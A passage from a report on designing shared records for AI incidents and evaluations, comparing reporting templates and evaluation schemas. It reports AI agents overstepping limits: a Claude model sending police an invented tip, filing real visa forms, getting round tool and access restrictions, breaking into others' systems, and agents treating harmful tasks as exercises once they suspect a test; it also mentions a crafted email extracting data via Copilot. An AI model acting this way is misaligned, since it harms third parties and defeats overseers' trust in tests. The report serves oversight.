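The European Commission has two incident-reporting templates, a draft for high-risk systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues find that the Commission identifies a system by its EU database number, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. Those details suit a single registered product better than a language model that runs inside thousands of products. For general-purpose models, the EU's drafters put more weight on explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes a 2025 draft of the Code of Practice that called for the chain of events, as far as the developer could reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis.

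Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed components for a mandatory report, but not a finished form. The components are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Sidhu and colleagues compare these three approaches and add their own template.

A crosswalk is a table that matches the fields in one format to those in another. This one covers the five subjects every incident record needs.

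| | OECD | European Commission | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues | What conversion loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence (optional) | Start, end and detection, without definitions | A timeline | Start, detection and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown | Detection and end disappear in the OECD form |
| System | Name, version, developer or deployer (optional); autonomy level | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | System cards, model cards, datasheets | Model name and version (required); setup in free text | A product's serial number may not reveal which model it runs |
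| Cause | Coded link between system and event (required); tick boxes for model, training data and misuse | What went wrong and the likely cause; root cause in the final report | Detailed categories from the start | Nine coded factors, plus free text | "Human error" could be the user's or the company's |
| Harm | Five levels of severity and seven types (required) | Main types and severity | The same, plus whether anyone can repair the harm and how often it occurs | Seven types; numbers affected; economic damage | Severity levels have no counterpart in the last template |
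| Affected parties | Eight coded groups (optional) | Users | People and organisations | Free text, with separate counts of users and non-users | Anyone who was not a user may drop out of the Commission's form |

In the rows on harm, the OECD and Sidhu and colleagues each have seven named types and an "other". Five of the seven correspond closely: physical, psychological, environmental, reputational and financial. But the OECD has one type for human or fundamental rights, where Sidhu and colleagues have separate types for discrimination and privacy. Converting "privacy" to "rights" therefore loses detail that can only be recovered by rereading the case. The OECD's type for critical infrastructure has no counterpart and would go under "other", even though disruption of such infrastructure carries the EU's shortest reporting deadline.

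The OECD requires reporters to fill in the harm field for hazards, meaning events that could have caused harm, as well as for incidents. "Physical" can therefore mean that someone was hurt or that someone might have been, and only the severity field distinguishes the two. A converter that copied only the harm type would make potential injuries look like actual ones.

Sidhu and colleagues define the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning. In the permit case from the first section, that would be 2 August, when the fault ended, although the harm lasted until 20 August. An exchange that tracks both needs two end dates.

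Public databases contain less information to convert into a shared record. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the fields of the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Neither had a field for the application's version or the incident's severity or cause. Only the AI Incident Database named the affected parties, and only AIAAIC named the sector.

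### What agents add

Any of the four templates could hold the sentence "the agent filed a form on a live government website". An engineer at another laboratory would also want to know the agent's instructions, which tools it had, what it was allowed to do with them and what it saw just before it acted. The OECD form has optional fields for the system's task and level of autonomy. Sidhu and colleagues provide one optional field that covers both autonomy and connections to outside tools.

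Ezell and colleagues work backwards from the possible causes of an agent incident to the evidence that would confirm or exclude each one. They group the causes into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried the action out. (The term implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind.)

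In one incident, an Anthropic model filed visa forms on a live State Department site. The practice page was unavailable, which is a contextual factor. The model looked for the real page instead of stopping, which is a decision error. Nothing in its setup prevented it from submitting the form, which is a system factor. Each cause has a different remedy, and a record that blamed only "the model" would not help identify any of them.

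Much of the evidence is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues divide it between the report and a store that investigators can open on request.

| Evidence | Goes in the report | Stays with the developer or deployer for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts that bear on the event | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, harmless settings such as temperature | Training details, logs of changes, access to the same version for a re-run |
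| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do, whether it requires a login | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, how the agent gained access, any errors |

The logs include the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out what to do. Ezell and colleagues consider traces useful for investigating all three kinds of cause but warn that a trace does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. A reporter should therefore enter a trace as evidence and keep it out of the field for causes.

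*The Agent Incident Registry* is the best test of whether outsiders can fill in such fields, and the results are poor. The registry is built around agents and codes 487 public disclosures. Tool access is unknown in all of them, and how the safeguards performed is unknown in 390 (80%). More diligent coding would not help, because journalists and outside researchers rarely have the logs. If an exchange includes these fields, the organisation running the agent has to fill them in.

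That organisation also has to keep the logs long enough. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage rules. The company evidently still had the transcript of the test in which its model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July 2026. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, a log kept for 30 days would have expired on 17 August, more than a month before anyone looked.

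Agent fields can also have similar scales but record different things. The OECD and the registry both use four levels of autonomy, but the OECD's field records the system's maximum autonomy, while the registry's records the independence the agent actually exercised in the event. Pairing the levels in order could therefore produce errors. For example, the registry gives its lowest level to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email extract private data, because the retrieval happened while a user was asking Copilot for something, but the product's maximum autonomy could be higher.

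### How much to require

The closest medical model is the reporting of suspected side effects from medicines. Drug companies and regulators exchange these reports in E2B, a format from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which is a body of regulators and industry associations. E2B has hundreds of possible data elements, but a valid case needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected adverse reaction. It does not need proof that the medicine caused the reaction.

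An AI version of a drug side-effect report would have an identifiable reporter, an identifiable system, an event and an affected party (or, for a near miss, the party at risk). The OECD's mandatory fields cover the reporter and the event but leave the system optional. By that standard this is a serious gap, like accepting a side-effect report that doesn't name the drug.

The OECD wants anyone to be able to report an incident, but a member of the public often cannot tell which model is behind a chat window. Drug safety reporting handles a similar problem well, because a patient's age or sex can be enough to make the patient "identifiable". Likewise, "the chat assistant on this airline's website on 3 March" could be enough to open an AI record, with the model's name added later. The comparison is imperfect because the system behind that chat window, unlike a medicine, may change overnight.

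A record needs only four elements to be valid, but those alone don't make it very useful. The core would have eleven required fields: those four elements, four of the facts that decide most legal thresholds (harm and severity, instruction, stage, and deception), and three dates explained in the worked example below. Everything else could go in optional modules, such as one for agents that opens only when the system used tools.

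Logs expire and staff move on, so there may be no second chance to collect evidence. That is a good reason to preserve evidence from the first day, but a weaker reason to require all of it in a long first report. Long forms tend to be left mostly empty, which prevents the comparisons between cases that a short form completed by everyone would allow. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, including one from CSET with 70 criteria, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these schemes across the whole database.

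### Codes and the reporter's own words

Health care uses both codes, which a computer can count, and free text, which preserves what the codes fail to anticipate. Its experience suggests that building a crosswalk from local terms to shared codes is more than clerical work.

LOINC is a code system for laboratory tests and other observations, maintained by the Regenstrief Institute. It defines a test by the substance, the property measured, the timing, the specimen, the scale and sometimes the method. A hospital cannot find a test's LOINC code from the name "glucose" alone, because the code differs between serum and urine, and between results in milligrams per decilitre and millimoles per litre. Somebody who knows the laboratory has to supply the missing attributes.

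SNOMED CT, a much larger vocabulary for diagnoses, findings and procedures, handles differences in detail by arranging its terms in a hierarchy. Viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, so a search for pneumonia can also find the patients whose doctors recorded the viral form. But if a doctor wrote only "pneumonia", no mapping can show whether a virus caused it.

Developers' own labels for AI incidents have the same weakness as "glucose". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the company's October cases into four groups. Claude, the company's model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a page-fetching tool.

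The Philadelphia police tip and the visa forms both appear to belong in Anthropic's sensitive forms group, even though a practice page was unavailable in the visa case and nothing had blocked the agent in Philadelphia. The label describes a behaviour, not its cause or any resulting harm, so mapping Anthropic's groups to the OECD's harm types would be guesswork.

The organisation that knows the case should choose the codes. The code list should have broad terms above narrow ones, so that a reporter who knows only that a tool failed doesn't have to guess how. Each line of a crosswalk should state whether the two terms mean the same thing, one is broader than the other, or they only overlap. The record should keep the original wording beside the code, as E2B does for the reporter's description of a reaction, so that an analyst can later correct a bad mapping.

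For the free text in their template, Sidhu and colleagues also instruct reporters to describe what the system did or failed to do and to leave out causal explanations. This rule is useful because an investigation may overturn an explanation such as "became confused" without changing the fact that the system "filed three applications on the live site."

### Several harm taxonomies, several legal definitions

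The AI Incident Database can host several taxonomies because they describe different aspects of an incident. CSET's framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and its annotators mark each label "known" or "potential". One MIT taxonomy sorts incidents into seven broad risk domains, and another records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether the cause was intentional and when it occurred.

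One event can have labels from all of these. Annotators using MIT's second taxonomy might disagree about whether the police tip came before or after deployment, since Anthropic was testing a model it had already released. The disagreement would do little damage, because the record could hold both labels with the names of the people who chose them, and nobody's duties would change.

Disagreements between legal definitions differ from those between taxonomies because, as Sidhu and colleagues put it, a legal definition determines obligations. If an event qualifies under one law but not another, the company has to analyse it twice, often before it knows the facts, and may break the law if it gets either answer wrong. It cannot attach both answers and let readers choose. Taxonomies can stay different, but legislators eventually have to reconcile their definitions or at least accept one another's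 reports.

If half the records carry CSET labels and the other half carry MIT labels, nobody can count incidents by type of harm across the whole set. An exchange should therefore require one short list of harm types for statistics and accept any other labels as extras. It should also store the taxonomy version with each label, because taxonomies become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology that preceded today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

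### Updates and missing values

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show why a single filing is rarely enough. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review in a first pass, and found no other cases as severe.

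A report filed in July and never updated would still list three incidents. The company's first search also missed cases because of where it looked, so a statement such as "no further cases found" needs a note of what the search covered.

Under the template from Sidhu and colleagues, a reporter marks each filing as initial, follow-up or final. The receiving body gives the first filing a number, which the reporter quotes in later ones. E2B has long used a similar system, keeping one case number through every follow-up. A single filing would come too late for emergencies and short legal deadlines, though it would be less work for both sides and keep early mistakes out of circulation. The more likely problem with staged reports is that the final one never arrives. An exchange can reduce that risk by showing every record as open until its owner closes it and publishing how many have stayed open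 for more than, say, six months.

Staged reports also need a way to show what is missing or uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues have reporters mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown. An estimate is more useful with a range, so reporters should enter "late September" as 21 to 30 September. Otherwise, some software will eventually convert it to 30 September and treat that date as exact.

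"Unknown" can cover several situations that a reader needs to tell apart. The current version of E2B has separate codes for information that is unknown, that the reporter asked for but didn't get, that nobody asked for, and that the sender has but is masking. AI records need the code for masked information as much as medical records do. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic knew who they were, so the names should be marked "withheld" in a public copy but could be included in a regulator's copy.

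A blank field should never be read as a "no". When a source mentions no safeguards, the registry's coders enter "unknown", because a news story's failure to mention guardrails is not evidence that the agent had none.

### A worked record

The two form-filing cases from October are a fair test of the eleven-field core, because much of the information is public and some of it is missing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions from Anthropic's report. The company told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but it did not rule out submitting forms. The model landed on a page about an unsolved killing and wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description"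 near the street named there, although the page contained no description.

The fullest public accounts of the visa forms come from minor outlets, so Anthropic needs to confirm the entries. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that either the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the breakdown by month.

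| Field | Police tip | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A non-frontier Anthropic model; version to follow |
| Event | Sent an invented tip through a police web form | Filed 20 incomplete applications on the live site |
| Affected party | Philadelphia Police Department | US State Department |
| Harm and severity | None known; the tip carried a spam mark and never reached investigators | None known; the department processed no application |
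| Instructed? | In part: the task was open-ended and allowed forms | No: the task was to complete a practice form |
| Stage | Internal test | Internal test |
| Deceived its developer? | Not alleged | Not alleged |
| Start | 18 July 2026 (known) | May 2026 (known to the month); 1 filing then, 19 in August |
| Detection | 21 to 30 September 2026 (estimated) | Unknown; no later than early October |
| Affected party told | 7 October 2026 (known) | Early October 2026 (estimated) |
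| *Agent module:* tools | Live web access, including forms | Live web access, including forms |
| *Agent module:* trigger | A random page contained a tip form | The practice page was unavailable |

A plain yes or no in the "instructed" row would have been misleading. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That fits the visa forms. In Philadelphia, though, the model was arguably following the company's instructions, and the fault lay at least partly in those instructions. A developer who read only "agent submitted a false form" might retrain the model when the prompt needed rewriting.

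The three dates in the police case separate two delays within the 81 days from 18 July to 7 October. Detection took 65 to 74 days, and telling the police took the remaining 7 to 16. Detection therefore accounted for at least four-fifths of the total. Better scanning of test transcripts would shorten the first delay, and a faster decision to notify the police would shorten the second.

Leaving out any one date hides part of what happened. Without the detection date, the company appears to have known about the tip for almost three months before reporting it. Without the date of notice, it appears to have told the police as soon as it found out. Without the start date, nobody can tell that the tip went unnoticed for more than two months. Press coverage has already conflated the delay in detecting the tip with the delay in reporting it. Bot Mutiny describes a two-month delay in "detecting and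 reporting" the tip, whereas The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the company took two months to report it.

The OECD form can record only the 18 July date. Sidhu and colleagues' template has fields for the start and detection dates and automatically stamps the day the report reaches the receiving body. That stamp would not show when the police heard, since a company can notify a regulator and the victim weeks apart.

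The visa record needs the number of applications as well as their dates. Cross reports that Anthropic found the incidents through an internal audit that began in July. If that and the EconoTimes figures are both right, the model filed 19 of the 20 applications after Anthropic started looking for this kind of behaviour. The OECD gives only one date, May, which would not show this.

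## Designing the evaluation record

Incident records often lack detail because nobody logged the evidence or the logs expired before anyone looked. Evaluation records usually lack detail because testers leave it out. The software that runs a test automatically logs the prompts, settings and replies, but the tester often publishes only a score. Designing the evaluation record mostly means deciding how much of that log must accompany the score.

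### Why a score needs its settings

MMLU, the test on which LLaMA 65B got both 63.7 and 48.8, is multiple-choice, with four possible answers to each question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an investigation from 2023, traced the gap mainly to how each testing program works out which answer the model has chosen. Three programs gave these scores:

| Program | How it reads the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
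|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code from MMLU's creators | Picks whichever of the letters A to D the model considers most probable | 63.6 | 55.8 | 26.2 |
| HELM, from Stanford University | Has the model write its answer, which must be the right letter | 63.7 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
| LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI (early 2023 version) | Compares the probabilities of the four answers written out in full | 48.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

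If the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", HELM marks the answer wrong. The original code compares only the four answer letters, so it may mark the same answer right.

No fixed correction can convert one set of scores into another. LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower with the Harness than with HELM, while GPT-NeoX scored 8 points higher. Falcon ranked ahead of LLaMA with the Harness but not with HELM.

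A record needs the version of the harness as well as its name, because the developers may change the method. EleutherAI soon rewrote its MMLU test to match the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes moving away from a method that an earlier edition of HELM had used.

The problem also affects newer models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) shows two scores for the model QwQ-32B on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. One source reports 76.4 and another reports 12.0.

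Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, can mislead even when everyone uses the same formula. Lower is better. Testers add up the model's prediction loss over the whole text, divide by the text's length and take the exponential:

perplexity = e^(total loss ÷ length)

Some programs measure text length in words, and others in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, both calculated from the same total loss. The natural logarithms of these figures give the average loss, 1.699 per token and 2.174 per word. Because the total loss is the same, dividing the loss per word by the loss per token gives 2.174 ÷ 1.699 = 1.28 tokens per word.

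Suppose an engineer compresses this model to save memory, measures 8.79 with a per-word program, and finds 5.47 in a published paper. The engineer would conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, when it might have done no harm.

The conversion factor also varies between models. OPT-6.7B has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word. Llama's perplexity is therefore half of OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. A perplexity figure in a record is of little use without the unit of length.

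### The record block by block

The Every Eval Ever schema stores each test run as one structured text file with five blocks of information. The table shows these blocks filled in for Lab B, the invented laboratory that tested Model M for abusive language.

| Block | What it records | Lab B's entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, how they relate to the model's developer, and whether the contributor ran it or copied it from a paper or leaderboard | Lab B; third party; direct run | Taking a developer's own result for an independent one |
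| Model | The model, and the hosted service or local software that ran it | Model M, version of 3 July, through the developer's service | Assuming that every host gives the same results |
| Settings | Temperature, limit on reply length and similar choices | Temperature 0.7; one reply per prompt; length limit not stated | Blaming the model for an effect of the settings |
| Results | One entry per metric, with its direction, type, range and uncertainty | 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1; lower is better | Reading a good score as a bad one |
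| Individual answers (optional) | Prompts, replies, marks and any use of tools, in a linked file | 200 prompts and replies, 62 of them marked abusive | Having to trust a total that nobody can check |

The file must also give the harness and its version. Lab B's original record had neither, so the entry would have to be "unknown".

The uncertainty field would help Lab B's readers. With 62 abusive replies out of 200, the standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200), or about 0.033, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 37%. If another laboratory tested a different model in the same way and got 28%, that result would not show that its model was safer.

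The file of individual answers has separate layouts for single questions, conversations and agents that use tools. Each row can include a hash, a short code computed from the text of the question and its reference answer. Two laboratories can compare hashes to check that they asked the same questions. Publishing the questions themselves, however, can spoil a test for later models.

The schema is still changing. *Review summary*, by the EvalEval Coalition, which maintains the schema, listed 79 open comments in July 2026. One reviewer pointed out that HELM's "mean win rate", which summarises many tests, has the same structure in the file as the score on a single test, so an analyst who averaged every entry would count some results twice. Another reviewer asked why the source block covers the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer but not to the creator of the test. The question is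 fair because one company can build the model, write the benchmark and run the evaluation.

### Converters and conflicting results

Few testers will reformat their logs by hand, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three common harnesses. Logs from Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, contain nearly everything in one place: the task, the settings, the agent's tools and limits, the scores and a trace of each attempt. If a second model scored the attempts, the converter can also keep that model's name and instructions.

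HELM spreads similar information over several files, so the converted record may have no overall score if the summary statistics file is missing. With LM Evaluation Harness, individual answers are available only if the tester chose to save them.

The LM Evaluation Harness converter also enters zero and marks an answer incorrect when the saved answer has no numeric score. This is the same mistake as reading a blank field in an incident report as a "no". An exchange that adopts the converter should change the default to "not scored".

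Each submission then goes through a validator, a program that checks whether the required fields are present and contain permitted values. The validator also warns of likely duplicates. It cannot verify that the values are accurate, for example that the tester used a temperature of 0.7.

The archive keeps conflicting results. Every run has its own random identifier, so both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores are valid records, and the harness field shows why they differ. Nobody may edit a record once the archive has accepted it. A contributor who finds an error submits a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. A retracted record also stays, with a flag and a reason, so others can still reproduce any analysis that used it.

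Batzner and colleagues consider a case in which an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard tested it with an outdated harness. The maintainers would mark the record as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new run, but they would not rule on which result was correct. This policy is sensible for an archive, but a regulator who needs a single figure would have to add a selection rule, such as taking the latest third-party run with complete settings.

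The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores from the archive to the pages where people download models. Those pages require only the test dataset, the task and the score, so most of the settings remain in the full record, which the page links to. The tool reports a conflict when a page already shows a different score for the same test. So far it handles four benchmarks. A model's author can hide results on the model's page, including unfavourable outside scores, but the full record would remain in the archive.

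### What partial records cost

Temperature and most other settings are optional in the schema. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a stricter standard would exclude most existing results, which would be expensive to rerun. They estimate that rerunning the archive's roughly 230,000 results would cost about $221,000 at mid-range prices, even assuming short tests with no agents.

This leniency leaves many gaps in the records. Every record in the archive includes the model's name. But when the 31 source formats are weighted equally, only 23% of rows give the temperature and 27% give the inference platform, the service that ran the model. When every row is weighted equally, the platform is missing from 98%, as noted in the first section. Large sources dominate that second average, and one of them, the research-paper site alphaXiv, supplies 71% of the rows.

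The two averages are easy to confuse. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports 2% for the platform and "less than 25%" for temperature in the same sentence, although the first figure is calculated over rows and the second over formats.

Evaluation Cards is a public website that draws on the same archive and flags such gaps. Reuel and colleagues used it to examine 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with an average of 16.6% in the outsiders' records.

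Outside checks are also rare, since only 1.8% of pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 sets. Without the settings, a reader usually cannot find out why two scores differ.

This is acceptable in a public archive, because a stricter rule would leave it with far fewer records. It is harder to justify in an exchange between laboratories and government testers, since its members ran the tests and should still have the logs. The exchange could use the general schema with a profile, which is an agreed set of restrictions on a standard for one purpose. The profile would require new results to include the harness version, temperature, length limit and inference platform. Older records could stay in, marked as incomplete.

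### Rerunning old tests

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether detailed records help explain disagreements. They reran fourteen HELM tests on three older models (Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon), converted HELM's official results and their own to the common format, and compared the two answer by answer. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and test. Most scores agreed closely, and the larger mismatches had causes that an overall score would have hidden.

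All three failed matches came from a test in which the model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. Each side had 1,000 examples with the same numbering, but none of the questions matched. A newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order before the software drew its sample. Anyone who matched the examples by number would have compared answers to different questions, but the hashes showed that the questions differed.

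Pythia's official score on a reasoning test was zero because all its recorded replies were blank. The model had produced text, but each reply began with a line break, which the software treated as a signal to stop. In the rerun, on different serving software, the replies were not blank and Pythia's score was low but above zero.

On a test of factual knowledge, the two sets of scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. Chance is enough to explain this, because the test uses a high temperature. If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly on a given run, two runs will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 92.3% when *p* is 0.04. The formula is approximate here because the official files kept one reply per question and the rerun kept five.

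The common record revealed these discrepancies but not always their causes. To explain the blank replies, the researchers had to go back to HELM's own files and source code. A shared record should therefore link to the original log, and whoever ran the test should keep that log.

### What safety evaluations need in addition

Safety evaluations often measure what a model could do if misused, or how an agent behaves when it has real tools. Their results depend on more test conditions than scores on a knowledge test do.

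One of these is the agent's scaffolding. Batzner and colleagues give results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research:

| Model | With Claude Code | With CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

The newer model looks far more capable with one scaffold and less capable with the other. A regulator who asked whether it was an improvement could get either answer, so each score has to be recorded with the scaffold as well as the model.

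The table below lists six things that a safety record should contain and how far the existing tools cover them.

| Item | What to record | Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Agent software and version, tools, limits | The schema has room for it, but the plan and limits are missing from every agent result that Reuel and colleagues examined |
| Effort to draw out ability | Attempts per task, token budget, prompts tried, extra training, staff time | Partly covered; no named field for staff time or extra training |
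| Safeguards | Which ones were on and which were off | No named field |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Number of cases found and how the tester looked for them | A topic in the Evaluation Cards framework, with no field for what the tester saw |
| Access | Public or special version, view of the model's reasoning or internal workings, time allowed | The hosting service and the evaluator's relationship to the developer, but not the depth of access |
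| Claim | What the result supports and what it does not | The goal and limitations of the benchmark, but not of the individual result |

Testers' effort matters because a weak result may mean only that they didn't try very hard. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on a joint test by government AI institutes in which models attempted 79 hacking exercises ten times each. One model solved 45 of the exercises on some attempts but failed them on others. Its published score would be very different depending on whether testers allowed one attempt or counted any success in ten.

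The meaning of a test result depends on which safeguards were on. The July 2026 tests in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face ran with some of the usual safeguards off. Such a test can show what someone might do with the model after getting past its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about the product that ordinary customers use.

In the joint test, some agents also appeared to detect that they were in a simulation. One agreed to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, and described the task as an exercise. The reviewers noted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for another, out of 156 tasks each.

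These cases are hard to interpret because the agent might have refused in a real setting, or it might have been willing all along. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so an entry of "none found" needs a note of how the tester searched, as it would in an incident report.

Existing tools handle the claim worse than any other item in the record, and it may be the most useful item to a regulator. Lab B's claim could read: "Model M, on its developer's service, gives abusive replies to about a third of prompts written to provoke them. This does not estimate how often ordinary users see abuse." Wording like this would prevent the common mistake of reading the number as the rate of abuse in ordinary use.

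Evaluation Cards offers a step in this direction. Its summary view replaces technical warnings with plain ones, such as a note that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the completeness score measures documentation and not the quality of the test, so a developer could fill in every field for a poor evaluation and present the score as proof of safety. The median benchmark has only about three of the 28 fields filled in.

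Developers' system cards, the long safety reports that accompany new models, discuss several of the six items, usually in prose. A careful reader can learn a lot from them, but software cannot reliably identify which safeguards were off in each test. A developer could fix this by publishing a structured record for each result alongside the card.

### Joint tests by governments and companies

Government AI institutes in ten jurisdictions have tried to solve the problem by agreeing on a method before they run a test. They belong to a network founded in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute dates the network's first two joint exercises to November 2024 and February 2025. The report on the second, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has detailed sections on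 nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu.

The third exercise tested agents, and the network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise had two parts with quite different designs.

Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes took tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. They translated the tasks and the simulated tools into eight languages. Singapore ran the main tests on a toolkit called Moonshot and sent the outputs back for the institutes to mark. Two other models also marked the outputs so the institutes could compare automatic and human marking.

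Running the main tests in one place removed differences between harnesses, but other problems remained. Sometimes a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. Some annotators passed or failed nearly everything, while others more readily chose "not applicable". Depending on the language, one automatic marking model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A record of an automatically marked test should therefore include the name of the marking model and how often it agreed with people in that language.

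The definition of a "pass" is a bigger problem because the pass rate mixes dangerous behaviour with incompetence. The two models passed only about 46% and 23% of the tasks, but in one group of harmless tasks, an agent also failed if it could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. Incompetence will probably decrease as models improve, even if dangerous behaviour does not. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for different kinds of task, and an exchange should go further by giving "harmful" and "unable" different codes.

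The second part, on hacking, is closer to a real test of interoperability because three institutes ran the models themselves. Britain's institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia agreed to use Inspect, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens and the same basic tools. Each then varied some of the settings.

Even this careful baseline did not account for two settings that limit how unusual the next word can be. Raising the temperature hurt one model's performance and hardly affected the other's, and the institutes think this may be because the models differed in those settings. A record that listed only the temperature would have made the two set-ups look identical.

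Readers could also have wrongly blamed the token budget for one model's failures on the harder set of exercises. The model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but its success rate barely changed when the institutes doubled the budget, because it had been using its tokens on approaches that did not work. A record should include the reason each attempt ended, and a tester who sees many attempts hit the limit should run some with a higher one.

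The published results have limited use as shared records because the report identifies the models only as A, B, C and so on. Anonymous labels suited an exercise meant to improve methods rather than rank products, but they prevent anyone from linking the results to other evidence about the same models.

The exercise also shows that a single "evaluator" field may be too simple. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya contributed tasks, translations and analysis, and Canada contributed translations, marking and analysis, but neither has a documented model run. The documents do not show whether this was their choice. Separate fields for who designed, ran, marked and analysed a test would show how the work was divided and which participants might be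 able to repeat the test.

The network has since turned to written guidance. NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluation after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The network's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), followed in July. It begins with how to define an evaluation's objectives and select tests. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues count only the three published exercises.

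Anthropic and OpenAI tried a looser arrangement in the summer of 2025. Each ran its in-house alignment tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published its findings that August. They did not need a common test set or log format, which presumably made the exercise easier to arrange, but it produced two separate reports instead of one set of comparable records. Each company also knew its own models much better than its rival's, so equal effort would have been hard to guarantee.

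A shared evaluation record has to include the number of refusals, because the error rate depends on whether refused questions are counted. In OpenAI's tests for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's own reasoning models declined less often and made more errors. Suppose a model declines 70 out of 100 questions and gets 6 of the other 30 wrong. Its error rate is 6% of all the questions but 20% of those it answered.

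## Identifying models and matching reports of the same event

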